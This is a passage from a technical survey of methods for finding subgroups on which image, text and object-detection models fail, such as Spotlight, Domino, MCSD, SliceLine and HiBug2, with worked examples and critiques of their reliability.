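GEORGE, the method of Sohoni and colleagues, divides the images of each class into clusters, then measures how well the network does on each cluster. Sohoni and colleagues found that standard clustering methods often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. This was a serious problem because networks often do poorly on rare subgroups. They therefore deliberately made more clusters than they needed, kept the small ones that were well separated, and discarded the rest.

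Accuracy on the worst cluster gave a rough estimate of accuracy on the worst true subgroup. On average, the estimate's error was less than half the error from using overall accuracy instead. For example, if a classifier scores 95% overall and 75% on its worst subgroup, overall accuracy is off by 20 points. An estimate with less than half that error would lie between 65% and 85%.

Sohoni and colleagues then retrained each network to do as well as possible on its worst cluster, which didn't require anyone to name the clusters. The retraining cut the error rate on the worst true subgroup by 22% on average, compared with 51% when they used the true subgroup labels.

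Some current work still starts by clustering. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) look for failures in classifiers of military vehicles. CLIP embeddings mostly reflect the largest or most striking object in a picture, so the researchers subtract the average embedding of each class from the embeddings of its images, which should leave mainly the surroundings. They cluster what remains and have OpenAI's GPT-5 mini describe ten images from each cluster in five words.

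Clustering that ignores errors can split a region where the model performs poorly among several clusters. d'Eon and colleagues compared Spotlight, which uses the errors from the start, with ordinary Gaussian clustering on four datasets. On three of them, Spotlight's first region had a higher average loss than any cluster. On the fourth, two clusters had a higher average loss than Spotlight's first region but contained fewer inputs.

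### Searches that use the errors

Spotlight moves a soft-edged ball through the last layer of the model under test until the average loss inside is as high as possible. An input with embedding $x_i$ gets the weight

$$k_i = \max\left(1 - \tau\,\lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2,\; 0\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the centre of the ball and $\tau$ controls its width. With $\tau = 1$, an input at the centre has weight 1, an input at distance 0.5 has weight 0.75, and anything at distance 1 or more has weight 0. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on input $i$, the search solves

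$$\max_{\mu,\,\tau}\; \sum_i \frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}\,\ell_i \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i k_i \ge S.$$

The minimum total weight $S$ keeps the ball from shrinking onto the single worst input. The search starts with a ball that covers the whole dataset and shrinks it over 5,000 small adjustments of centre and width. This took less than a minute on one graphics processor. To find another region, the program reduces each input's loss in proportion to its weight in the first region and repeats the search.

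The minimum weight limits how rare a weakness the method can isolate. D'Eon and colleagues set it at 2% of the data for images, because smaller regions showed no common theme and larger ones were too broad. In the invented test set of 10,000 pedestrians, 2% is a total weight of 200. Each input can weigh at most 1, so the 40 wheelchair users could contribute at most 40, a fifth of that total.

On a network that labels faces as male or female, five successive searches found faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The searches had no access to labels for age or race. By contrast, the images with the highest individual losses had no common theme. The clearest discovery was on a classifier of Amazon reviews, where the first region consisted of reviews in Spanish. The classifier was trained only on English sentences and consistently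 labelled the Spanish reviews negative. Results on chest X-rays were weaker. Spotlight picked out images with very high contrast and images with the letter R at the side, but d'Eon and colleagues could also see both patterns in the images with the highest losses.

Domino replaces the single ball with many clusters and takes account of the kind of error. Each cluster $j$ has a typical location in CLIP space, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. The program chooses the clusters that make the data most probable, by maximising

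$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\; P(z_i \mid S_j)\; P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\; P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding, $y_i$ the true label and $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction. It does so by alternating two steps: it computes how probably each image belongs to each cluster, then recalculates the clusters from those probabilities.

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much errors count relative to appearance. Suppose two clusters of equal size fit an X-ray's embedding equally well. In both, 80% of the images show a collapsed lung, but the network predicts "healthy" for 70% of the images in one and 10% in the other. If the X-ray shows a collapsed lung that the network missed, the label and prediction terms multiply to 0.56 in the error-prone cluster and 0.08 in the other. The X-ray is then 7 times as likely to belong to the error-prone cluster if $\gamma$ is 1, and 49 times as likely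 if $\gamma$ is 2. At $\gamma = 0$, errors would not affect the clusters. At very high values, the images would be sorted by true label and prediction, regardless of appearance. Eyuboglu and colleagues included that sorting as a baseline, and it beat their method on weaknesses caused by misleading correlations.

Domino describes a cluster by averaging its embeddings, subtracting the average for the cluster's most common class, and picking the phrase closest to the result from a list of thousands. The subtraction keeps Domino from describing a cluster of missed cars as "car". In tests with planted subgroups of photographs, the correct name ranked first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of weakness, and was among the top ten in roughly half.

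Jain and colleagues used a simpler boundary, training a linear classifier for each class to predict from an image's CLIP embedding whether the model under test would classify the image correctly. The direction perpendicular to the boundary is the failure direction, and the images furthest along it are those the model should find hardest. To caption this direction, they took the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a person with a moustache", subtracted the embedding of a general phrase such as "a photo of a person", and chose the phrase whose remainder was closest to the failure direction. When they deliberately made old women and young men rare in the training data, these two groups made up 33% of the test images but 89% of those the linear classifier flagged as errors.

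If the linear classifier can't predict errors on held-out images, the model has no consistent failure of this simple kind. Most clustering methods can't show this, because they return clusters whether or not such a failure exists. But this method finds only one direction per class, so a class with two unrelated weaknesses may get a direction that represents neither well.

Plumb and colleagues' method, PlaneSpot, compresses the last-layer embeddings of all images in one class into a two-dimensional map. It does this with scvis, a tool biologists use to identify cell types, which also involves finding small groups among many points. PlaneSpot rescales both map coordinates to run from 0 to 1 and adds a third, the network's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight $w$. Two images at the same place on the map, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.2, are then $0.7w$ apart. PlaneSpot clusters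 the points with a Gaussian mixture and chooses the number of clusters using a standard statistical criterion that penalises extra ones. It ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors, a score that put the large group of occluded pedestrians first in the invented example.

Researchers still group inputs by both their content and the model's predictions. *AIA²* (2026) joins each text's embedding to the classifier's output probabilities before clustering. The embeddings alone leave out the classifier's predictions, but clustering only the outputs would group unrelated texts that happen to get similar predictions.

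### Maximising loss and compactness together

Domino and PlaneSpot encourage coherence only indirectly, through the clustering. MCSD, which Yu and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, makes it part of the objective, using the manifold compactness measure described in the previous section. It embeds every image with CLIP, links each one to its ten nearest neighbours, and solves

$$\max_{w}\; \sum_i w_i \ell_i + \lambda \sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j q_{ij} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n, \quad 0 \le w_i \le 1.$$

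Here $w_i$ is 1 if image $i$ is fully in the subgroup and 0 if it is outside, $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on that image, and $q_{ij}$ marks the nearest-neighbour links, as in the compactness formula. The first sum rewards high loss, and the double sum rewards links between members. The subgroup can contain at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the $n$ images.

Adding an image never lowers the total, so the search always fills the quota. For a fixed size, the objective therefore amounts to

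$$\text{average loss} + \lambda \times \text{compactness}.$$

For example, one group might have an average loss of 2.0 and a compactness of 3, while another of equal size has an average loss of 1.2 and a compactness of 6. The high-loss group scores higher when $\lambda = 0.2$ (2.6 to 2.4), but the compact group scores higher when $\lambda = 1$ (7.2 to 5.0).

Rewarding links inside the group also separates it from the other images. Each image has exactly ten outgoing links, so a group of 100 has 1,000, and the more that stay inside the group, the fewer lead out of it.

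The optimisation is hard because the value of adding an image depends on which of its neighbours are already selected. Allowing fractional weights turns it into a quadratic programme, a standard type of problem that Yu and colleagues solve with the commercial software Gurobi. They prove that, under a condition that large datasets easily meet, at least one optimal solution has only weights of 0 and 1, so allowing fractions does not change the best attainable value. They then keep the images with the highest weights. On 16,811 face images this took 171 seconds, compared with 26 for Domino. To find a second subgroup, they remove the first and repeat the search.

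The user has to choose $\alpha$ and $\lambda$. Yu and colleagues set $\alpha$ by experience, at 5% for sets of fewer than 5,000 images and 1% for larger ones. For 10,000 pedestrians the quota would be 100, so the search would have to add at least 60 other people to the 40 wheelchair users, and could show only a quarter of the 400 occluded pedestrians in dark clothing. To set $\lambda$ in their case studies, they searched one half of the validation images and evaluated the result on the other half. They kept the value that gave the most compact subgroup on which the model's accuracy was at least 15 percentage points below its overall accuracy.

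On the benchmark of planted weaknesses, MCSD's Precision@10 was 47% for misleading correlations, 61% for rare subgroups and 61% for mislabelled ones. In the same order, Domino scored 36%, 53% and 52%, and Spotlight scored 32%, 29% and 43%. The case studies used real datasets without planted weaknesses. The table shows the tested model's performance on the group each tool found, so a lower figure means a worse weakness. The last two rows give average precision, a detector score that reflects both missed objects and false alarms, and the other rows give accuracy in per cent.

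| Inputs searched | All inputs | MCSD | Domino | Spotlight | PlaneSpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces with blond hair | 76.4 | 33.8 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 68.4 |
| Faces without blond hair | 98.2 | 75.7 | 82.1 | 65.9 | 93.6 |
| Chest X-rays, ill | 45.5 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 19.5 | 42.8 |
| Chest X-rays, healthy | 91.0 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 64.9 | 69.5 |
| Toxic comments | 61.2 | 25.2 | 56.1 | 48.6 | 46.3 |
| Non-toxic comments | 90.9 | 60.8 | 87.9 | 91.0 | 96.5 |
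| Pedestrians | 71.4 | 53.8 | – | 57.3 | – |
| Traffic lights | 69.2 | 57.3 | – | 46.3 | – |

These figures come from test images that weren't used in the search, so a tool couldn't score well just by collecting known errors. MCSD and Spotlight each found the weaker group in four of the eight rows, but MCSD's group was more compact in all eight. Among the non-toxic comments, the groups from Spotlight and PlaneSpot weren't weak.

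More usefully, Yu and colleagues could identify what the inputs in each group MCSD found had in common. Sampled images from its group of blond faces all showed men, and those from its group of faces without blond hair showed women in old-fashioned, twentieth-century styles. The pedestrians and traffic lights were all in night scenes. The toxic comments mostly expressed positive attitudes towards minorities, which suggests that the classifier treated such attitudes as a sign that a comment was harmless.

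Yu and colleagues then tested whether these findings helped repair the models. They added validation images with the properties they had named to the training data. Where no label existed for a property, they added the discovered images instead. For faces, accuracy on the worst-performing labelled group rose from 38% to 60%, compared with 42% after adding the same number of random images. For X-rays, it rose from 40% to 70%, compared with 50% with random images. These gains are better evidence of real weaknesses than the compactness scores are.

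### Images that contain many objects

Researchers built most of these methods for classifiers. In a street scene with twenty pedestrians, an embedding of the whole image gives all of them the same position. If an object detector finds a woman in a bright coat but misses the man in black beside her, the embedding can't separate the two.

Labelling whole images as failures also makes a particular kind of error harder to find. Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians at random and every image contains twenty. If a single miss marks an image as a failure, 64% of the images will be marked, and the man in black will be one pedestrian among thousands in them.

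Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, compared whole-image and per-object analysis on a benchmark of detector errors that annotators had sorted by cause. They adapted FACTS, a 2023 method that clusters image embeddings, by marking an image as wrong if any box in it was wrong. Its Precision@10 was 0.28, against 0.73 for their own method, which examines each object separately. The two methods also differ in other ways, so a narrower test is more informative. In that test, they kept the models the same and compared matching each face with matching the whole image for one failure, "faces partially hidden by objects". Precision@10 was 0.80 for single faces and 0.60 for whole images.

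Whole-image embeddings remain useful for conditions that affect the entire scene, such as the darkness that MCSD found. For properties of individual objects, *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) instead embeds a crop of each object with its surroundings. The same approach works for a detector's false alarms because they have a location, even though they have no metadata.

### Clusters that nobody can name

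The main objection to all of these methods is that a cluster need not match any property a person can name. Alblas and colleagues added disturbances such as motion blur, snow and rain to dog photographs, and their method identified the disturbances. On military vehicles it grouped images by their surroundings, but the descriptions of different clusters overlapped. The vehicle images came partly from video, with little variety in the background, and CLIP's training data probably contained few similar images. Alblas and colleagues conclude that the method could speed up human inspection but can't yet replace it.

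A fluent description doesn't show that a cluster is coherent, since a captioning model can find something in common among almost any ten street scenes. Konforti and colleagues also point out that CLIP and similar models play no part in the failing network's decision. For example, "at night" may correctly describe a cluster of missed pedestrians when the cause is motion blur from long exposures. Konforti and colleagues' method avoids this problem by clustering the named concepts that the network uses to reach its answer, but it works only on networks built to use such concepts.

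People can also misjudge a cluster. D'Eon and colleagues could not identify what several groups of chest X-rays had in common, and noted that they were not radiologists. The 2023 user study *Where Does My Model Underperform?* examined how well such tools reveal naturally occurring errors to users with machine-learning experience.

Clustering can find failures that a list of properties misses, because the list contains only what people thought to include. Engineers would put night driving on any list for a pedestrian detector, so MCSD's discovery of it adds little. But few people checking an English review classifier would have recorded the language of each review, and hardly anyone would label portraits by the decade they seem to come from.

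Once someone has proposed a name for a cluster, such as "Spanish reviews", engineers no longer need the cluster itself. They can collect new Spanish reviews, including those the classifier gets right, and measure the error rate directly. A cluster without a name can still guide retraining, as GEORGE showed, but nobody can write it into an ODD or stage it on a test track.

Finding no recognisable cluster is weak evidence that a model is sound. The embedding may not separate the subgroup on which the model fails, the subgroup may be smaller than the minimum cluster size, or the viewer may miss the pattern. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could give engineers "a false sense of security", and recommend that they keep running standard tests on accurately labelled, representative data.

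## Searching combinations of named attributes

Engineers can list properties such as occlusion and clothing colour, record each one for every input, and then look for combinations with a high error rate. Every subgroup they find this way already has a description, whereas clustering methods find a group first and name it afterwards. However, the search can only find weaknesses that the listed properties describe.

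The search runs on a table with one row per input, or one row per object if the model is a detector. Each attribute has a column, and another column records whether the model got that row right. A subgroup is the set of rows that match a condition, such as "partly occluded and in dark clothing".

### How the number of combinations grows

If a table has $d$ properties with $v$ possible values each, the number of subgroups defined by exactly $k$ properties is

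$$\binom{d}{k}\,v^k.$$

Nine properties with two values each give 18 subgroups defined by one property, 144 defined by two and 672 defined by three. The total for combinations of one to nine properties is 19,682. For twenty properties with three values each, the total is more than a trillion.

Search programs can handle such numbers because most combinations match few inputs or none. Adding a condition never makes a group larger, so once a group falls below the minimum size, the program can skip every narrower group within it. Sagadeeva and Boehm applied this rule to 192 million rows of advertising data from the company Criteo. Only 209 of the 75.6 million different values in the columns were common enough to keep.

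The number of errors in a group also never rises when the program adds a condition, but the error rate can rise or fall. In the invented pedestrian test set, splitting the occluded group by clothing gives one part with a higher miss rate and one with a lower miss rate. A detector could have ordinary miss rates on dark clothing and at night, yet miss many people in dark clothing at night. A program that discarded every group with an ordinary error rate would never reach that combination.

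### SliceFinder and DivExplorer

SliceFinder searches the combinations level by level, starting with single properties, then pairs, then triples. It adds conditions only to subgroups that fail its tests for effect size and significance, and it stops when it has found as many passing subgroups as the user asked for. This saves time, but a listed subgroup can contain a smaller, unlisted one on which the model performs even worse.

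Chung and colleagues also offer a decision-tree version, which repeatedly splits the data by the property that best separates errors from correct answers. The resulting groups cannot overlap, so if "partly occluded" and "dark clothing" are both weak and share members, the tree finds at most one of them. When they planted weak subgroups in a dataset, the level-by-level search recovered them more accurately than the tree, and both did better than clustering.

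A search that runs many tests will flag some subgroups by chance. Eight tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, have a 34% chance of producing at least one. SliceFinder therefore sets an allowance for false alarms, uses some of it for each test and adds to it after each discovery. Sagadeeva and Boehm's program has no such control, and they argue that false discoveries are unlikely when the minimum subgroup size is large and a person inspects the results.

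Pastor and colleagues object to stopping the search early, because a group's error rate is a poor guide to the error rates of the subgroups inside it. Their tool, DivExplorer, measures every subgroup above a minimum share of the data. It uses algorithms from frequent pattern mining, which are also used to find products that shoppers often buy together, and it usually finishes in seconds.

A complete search can also reveal properties that offset a weakness. The COMPAS score wrongly rated 15.0% of African-American men who did not reoffend as high risk, compared with 8.8% overall. The rate was 9.7% for those with no earlier offences and 26.7% for those with more than three. DivExplorer also divides the gap between a subgroup's rate and the overall rate among the subgroup's properties. It uses Shapley values from game theory, which average each property's effect over every possible order of adding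 the properties. In the subgroup with the largest gap, the number of earlier offences contributed most, followed by race, while sex contributed little.

### One pruning step in SliceLine

SliceLine guarantees that it finds the highest-scoring subgroups without measuring all of them. Before counting the members of a combination, it works out the highest score that the combination could have. The combination's parents are the broader groups that one gets by dropping one of its conditions. It cannot contain more people than its smallest parent, or more misses than the parent with the fewest misses. If these two limits are $N$ and $M$, the score is at most

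$$\max_{\sigma \le s \le N}\left[\alpha\left(\frac{\min(M,s)}{s\,e}-1\right)-(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{s}-1\right)\right].$$

Here $s$ is the combination's unknown size and $\sigma$ is the minimum size. As before, $e$ is the overall error rate, $n$ is the number of inputs, and $\alpha$ is the weight that balances error rate against size. In the pedestrian example, $e$ is 5%, $n$ is 10,000, $\sigma$ is 100 and $\alpha$ is 0.95.

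Suppose that 500 pedestrians carry umbrellas and the detector misses 25 of them. The group "partly occluded, with an umbrella" can contain at most 500 people and 25 misses. If it had 100 members and included all 25 misses, it would score −1.15. With 500 members it would score −0.95, and sizes in between would give scores between these two. All of these scores are below SliceLine's cut-off of 0, so SliceLine drops the group without counting its members. It also drops every narrower group, such as partly occluded people with umbrellas and dark clothing.

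Now suppose 3,000 pedestrians wear dark clothing and the detector misses 210 of them. "Partly occluded, in dark clothing" can contain at most 2,000 people and 200 misses. Its highest possible score is 15.6, which it would get if it contained exactly 200 people and the detector missed them all. SliceLine therefore has to count the members, and it finds 400 people and 80 misses, which gives a score of 1.65. If the user wants only the worst subgroup, SliceLine can now drop any combination that cannot beat 1.65.

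SliceLine drops the umbrella group because the score penalises small groups, even though the group's miss rate could have been 25%, five times the average. The pruning is exact for the chosen score, but it does not guarantee that every dropped group is safe.

Sagadeeva and Boehm tested the effect of pruning on a table of 397 salaries after doubling its rows and columns. Without pruning or removing duplicate combinations, the program ran out of memory after four levels. On a census table with 14 columns, the pruned search ran out of candidates after level 12, so it stopped by itself. Strongly correlated columns make the search harder because adding a condition barely shrinks a group, and on three larger datasets the researchers had to stop at combinations of three or four properties. Kotsampougioukoglou and Tsoumakos later repeated the experiments independently and got matching results.

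### Turning photographs into a table

Photographs do not come with columns of attributes, so the Systematic Weakness Detector of Gannamaneni and colleagues uses the ODD to create them. For pedestrians, the team chose sex, age, skin colour, clothing colour, blur and size, drawing on a published classification of road users. They added occlusion for BDD100k, whose annotators had recorded it, and "construction worker" for the rail images, some of which show people working near the tracks.

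The program crops each pedestrian from the image, and CLIP assigns a value to each property the dataset does not already supply. SliceLine then searches single properties and pairs of properties. The researchers could switch off the pruning because there were so few properties.

The labels are the weak point. The team checked 60 pedestrians per label by hand to measure precision, the share of inputs with a given label that have the property. "Adult" was correct for at least 95% of the pedestrians given that label in all three driving and rail datasets. "Young" was correct for 69% in BDD100k but only 42% in the rail images.

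### Correcting for wrong labels

Wrong labels usually make a weak subgroup look better than it is, because they mix in people on whom the model does well. Suppose that "dark clothing" is right for 70% of the pedestrians with that label and "other clothing" for 95%. The detector misses 22.5% of those labelled dark and 6.25% of the rest. If $x$ is the true miss rate for dark clothing and $y$ is the true miss rate for other clothing, then

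$$0.70x + 0.30y = 0.225, \qquad 0.05x + 0.95y = 0.0625.$$

Solving for $x$ gives

$$x = \frac{0.95 \times 0.225 - 0.30 \times 0.0625}{0.70 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.195}{0.65} = 0.30.$$

The true miss rate for dark clothing is 30%, and for other clothing it is 5%.

The denominator measures how reliable the labels are. It would be zero if both labels were right half the time, because they would then carry no information. The Systematic Weakness Detector discards subgroups with a denominator close to zero. Checking only 60 images also leaves some uncertainty. A measured precision of 70% has a standard error of about 6 points. In the example, using 64% instead would give a miss rate of 32%, and using 76% would give 28%.

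The calculation assumes that the detector's errors are independent of CLIP's. Among people in dark clothing, the detector must miss the same proportion whether CLIP labels them correctly or wrongly, and the same must hold for people in other clothing. Gannamaneni and colleagues report that this is not always true. For example, a person in deep shadow may be hard for both networks.

The effect can be large. Suppose CLIP labels 1,000 pedestrians as wearing dark clothes and 9,000 as wearing other clothes, with the same precisions as before. The detector still misses 30% of the darkly dressed people CLIP recognises, but now misses 60% of those CLIP mislabels. The true miss rate for dark clothing rises to 42%, but the formula gives 29%. An exact version of the formula has extra terms for this dependence, but estimating them takes so much hand-labelling that the researchers left them out.

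For pairs of properties, the researchers multiplied the precisions of the two labels instead of checking new images. This adds the assumption that CLIP's mistakes on one property are unrelated to its mistakes on the other. Because the correction can go wrong, the tool searches once with the observed error rates and once with the corrected ones, then merges the two lists of results.

### Results on celebrity photographs

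CelebA has hand-made labels, so the team could compare the corrected rates with true ones. They tested a network that should recognise a person in each of the 202,599 photographs. It was right on 94.4% of them. Its wrong answers were often "artifact", apparently because it responded to an object such as a hat. In the worst subgroup, women wearing hats, the true error rate was 69%. The rate observed with CLIP's labels was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%.

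This was the clearest success among the tool's top seven subgroups, all of which involved hats. In the other six, the corrected rate was too high. For people with hats and no beard, the true rate was 51%, the observed rate 33% and the corrected rate 69%. Across all seven, the observed rates were off by 16 points on average and the corrected rates by 10. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating an error is safer than underestimating it.

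The correction also improved the ranking. Without it, the top subgroup was pale-skinned people in hats, even though CLIP labels pale skin poorly. The corrected search discarded that subgroup as unreliable. The merged top seven included the six worst subgroups according to the hand-made labels.

### Results on driving and rail models

The driving and rail datasets have no complete set of true labels, so the error rates in this table are corrected estimates. For each model, the table shows the worst and the largest of the top five subgroups.

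| Model and dataset | Overall error | Worst subgroup | Size | Estimated error | Largest subgroup | Size | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100k | 5.7% | Not blurry, occluded | 319 (14.2%) | 22.1% | Not blurry | 773 (34.4%) | 12.6% |
| SETR, Cityscapes | 1.5% | Adult, dark skin | 690 (9.2%) | 10.5% | Dark skin | 997 (13.3%) | 5.9% |
| Panoptic-FCN, RailSem19 | 64.4% | Young, dark skin | 173 (8.1%) | 100% | Young | 541 (25.5%) | 86.6% |

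Some of these estimates are fragile. All five top subgroups for the Faster R-CNN include "not blurry", a label that was correct for only 48% of the pedestrians given it. "Blurry" was correct for 71%, so the denominator is 0.19, and the correction magnifies the observed difference between the two groups about fivefold. For example, observed error rates of 7% for pedestrians labelled "not blurry" and 5% for those labelled "blurry" would give an estimate of 12.5% for pedestrians who are actually sharp. If the true precision of "not blurry" were 42%, about one standard error lower, the estimate would be 16%.

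The estimates also contradict one another. At the reported sizes and rates, the Faster R-CNN would miss about 107 sharp pedestrians in dark clothing but only 98 sharp pedestrians in total. The Cityscapes model would miss 72 dark-skinned adults but only 59 dark-skinned people of any age. For young people with dark skin in the rail images, the reported gap of 46 points implies an error rate of 110%, so the tool must have capped it at 100%.

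The subgroups are still useful leads, and some attributes, such as occlusion in BDD100k, were labelled by the dataset's annotators rather than by CLIP. But anyone who wants to rely on a figure such as 22% should first label a sample of the subgroup by hand and count the errors.

The researchers gave three reasons for leaving out small pedestrians. Neither CLIP nor a person can reliably label a figure of a few blurred pixels. Small figures are usually far away and so matter less for braking. Size also affects detection so strongly that it would have hidden other weaknesses in the search.

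The first and third reasons are sound for a study of other properties. The second is weaker, since a small box can also contain a child or, as the researchers acknowledge, a mostly hidden person. A train also takes far longer to stop than a car, so detecting distant people matters more for trains.

### Comparison with clustering methods

The top subgroups that Domino, Spotlight and the failure-direction method (SVM FD) found in CelebA's celebrity photographs were a poor match for the dataset's worst labelled subgroups but all had high error rates.

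| Method | Images in top subgroup | Error rate | Share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 11,726 | 62% | 64% |
| Spotlight | 4,050 | 92% | 33% |
| Failure directions | 2,642 | 43% | 24% |

Gannamaneni and colleagues consider Domino's subgroup too broad to act on, because a single property is unlikely to explain 64% of a network's misses. Domino's captions, such as "a photo of the vocalist person", were little help. The failure-direction caption, "a photo of a person wearing a hat", was accurate but left out that the network did worst on women.

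The published figures also suggest that the list of properties was incomplete. People in hats who were not bald account for about 38% of all misses, so most misses probably had another cause. Domino's captions mention singers and bands. A network that mistakes a person in a hat for an artifact might do the same with a person holding a microphone, but none of the nine properties covered held objects. Domino may have mixed several real weaknesses together, including one that the Systematic Weakness Detector could not have found.

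### Letting a model propose the properties

A language model can write a longer list of attributes. *HiBug* (Chen, Li and Xu) used ChatGPT to suggest them. Its successor, *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025), uses a GPT model to suggest attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, to describe how pairs of images differ, and to suggest which attributes might cause errors in the task. The GPT model then labels every image.

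HiBug2 searches level by level and drops any subgroup with fewer than ten images. It builds each new combination only from subgroups that survived the previous level, which made the search 510 times faster than checking every combination of four properties. It counts a subgroup as weak if the model scores at least 20 points lower on it than overall.

HiBug2 found hundreds or thousands of weak subgroups per model when it searched combinations of three properties. On photographs of five kinds of bear, it found 1,086 for the classifier ResNet18 and 499 for CLIP. On cars and pedestrians in the KITTI driving dataset, it found between 2,014 and 4,808 for each of four detectors. Many of these subgroups overlap, and some will be chance results. For a classifier with 78% accuracy, about 5% of random groups of ten images would fall at least 20 points below average by chance.

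On average, the tenth of subgroups on which each model did worst overlapped by 86% between detectors but by only 31% between classifiers. Chen and colleagues conclude that detectors share weaknesses because some objects are inherently hard to locate, whereas classifiers' weaknesses depend more on their training data.

In a test of whether the subgroups were useful, adding images from the weakest ones to the training data raised ResNet18's accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%, while adding random images raised it to 81.7%. A detector's average precision rose from 65.1% to 68.3% with images from the weakest subgroups and to 65.5% with random images.

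Wrong labels can distort a subgroup's measured error rate. With CLIP's labels, the error rate for women in hats appeared to be 38% instead of 69%. Chen and colleagues consider wrong labels a minor problem because a few misplaced images hardly change a subgroup's average, but that holds only if few labels are wrong. GPT models may label more accurately, but HiBug2 does not correct its error rates for any remaining mistakes.

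### Testing hypotheses about parts of an image

A table of separate properties cannot describe some weaknesses. A detector may mistake a dumpster for a truck because the two look alike, or miss a bicycle when a person stands in front of it. The labels "bicycle" and "occluded" do not record what is hiding the bicycle.

GH-ESD, the method of Zhang and colleagues, tests whole sentences such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". An earlier version was called SliceLens. The method has three steps:

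1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, lists reasons why a detector might fail at the task. To find patterns specific to the dataset, a vision-language model also describes regions of sample images, and Gemini turns recurring features into further hypotheses.
2. For each object or false alarm, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL looks at the marked region and answers whether the hypothesis applies. The method uses the model's relative preference for "yes" over "no" as a score between 0 and 1.
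3. Among regions that score above 0.5, the program checks whether errors become more common as the score rises. It sorts the regions by score, fits a straight line within a sliding window and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2.

The last step guards against hypotheses that sound plausible but do not predict errors, such as "very distant cars", which showed no consistent trend. But taking the steepest slope makes the test lenient. For example, if five regions have scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94 and only the last is an error, the slope is 20, a hundred times the threshold. Zhang and colleagues tried a stricter version that requires a strong and statistically significant rank correlation. It performed about equally well, which suggests the results don't depend on the lenient test.

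The GESD benchmark was built from more than 12,000 images. Three researchers examined the errors of four detectors and a segmentation model and defined 42 kinds of failure. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. The researchers replaced all other predictions with correct answers, so the benchmark tests whether a tool can recover the chosen failures when no others are present.

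On the detection failures, GH-ESD reached a Precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. It beat HiBug2 on both missed objects (0.79) and false alarms (0.64). Most of its success came from the language model's general knowledge. Hypotheses based on that knowledge alone scored 0.62, while those drawn from the images alone scored 0.21.

GH-ESD also produced a much shorter list, with 102 hypotheses against HiBug2's 3,666 subgroups. Gemini rated 74% of the hypotheses as matching a defined failure, compared with 36% of HiBug2's subgroups. Gemini also wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses, so its ratings may be biased towards its own wording.

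In a repair test, the researchers formed groups using GH-ESD's scores for bicycles partly hidden by people, then retrained a detector with extra weight on the groups it handled poorly. Average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2% to 33.6%, while ordinary retraining raised it only to 28.6%. But the targeted retraining also used a learning rate five times as high, which may explain part of the gain.

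### What a list leaves out

*LADDER* (2024) describes the trade-off between clustering, which produces incoherent groups, and fixed attributes, which miss some error patterns because the list is incomplete. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has an incomplete list, and add that a test set may contain too few of the situations that matter. A language model can suggest more attributes than a small team would, but it can also miss an important one.

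In return, engineers get descriptions they can use to photograph more women in hats, for example, or to stage a test with a pedestrian in dark clothing behind a parked car. A list of attributes also makes a negative result informative. If a test set has enough accurately labelled pedestrians in dark clothing, and the model misses them no more often than usual, engineers have evidence that dark clothing alone is not a problem under those conditions. Not finding a cluster of pedestrians in dark clothing would be much weaker evidence.

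Engineers can also use clustering to extend the list. For example, after Spotlight found the Spanish reviews, they could add a language column and search it in combination with the other properties.

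## Searching with generated or newly labelled inputs

Searching a test set cannot find a weakness on inputs that the set does not contain. In the invented test set of 10,000 pedestrians, none of the 40 wheelchair users is partly occluded, so searching every combination of attributes would not show whether the model fails on a wheelchair user half hidden by a parked car.

Engineers can create the missing inputs with a simulator or an image generator. If they have plenty of real data but few labels, they can generate new questions about existing photographs or choose carefully which examples people should label.

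### A map of failures

*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) tested a classifier of handwritten digits and a simulated car that steers by camera. Its program fills a map, a grid whose axes are features of the input. For digits, one axis can be boldness, measured by the number of light pixels, and the other can be discontinuity, measured by the distances between separate strokes.

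The search for misread fives works as follows:

1. The program converts real fives into curves that it can bend, and places them in the cells that match their features.
2. It picks a filled cell at random, bends the digit in it slightly, and runs the classifier on the result.
3. It measures the new digit's boldness and discontinuity to find its cell. The new digit takes the cell if the cell is empty or if the digit there is further from being misread.

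To measure how close a digit is to being misread, the program subtracts the classifier's highest confidence in any wrong answer from its confidence in "5". A negative result means the classifier misread the digit.

The program colours each cell by its failure probability, which is the classifier's error rate on all digits generated for that cell. The counts below are invented. The lower bound is the bottom of a 95% confidence interval.

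| Cell | Digits generated | Misread | Failure probability | Lower bound | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, unbroken | 60 | 3 | 5% | 2% | Pale |
| Thin, broken | 20 | 18 | 90% | 70% | Dark, with a border |
| Bold, unbroken | 10 | 9 | 90% | 60% | Dark, no border |
| Bold, broken | 0 | – | – | – | Blank |

A cell gets a border if its failure probability is above 80% and the lower bound is above 65%. The cell for bold, unbroken digits has the same failure probability as the cell for thin, broken ones, but it contains only ten digits, too few to bring the lower bound above 65%. The search never produced a digit for the blank cell, so that cell is no evidence that the classifier can read such digits.

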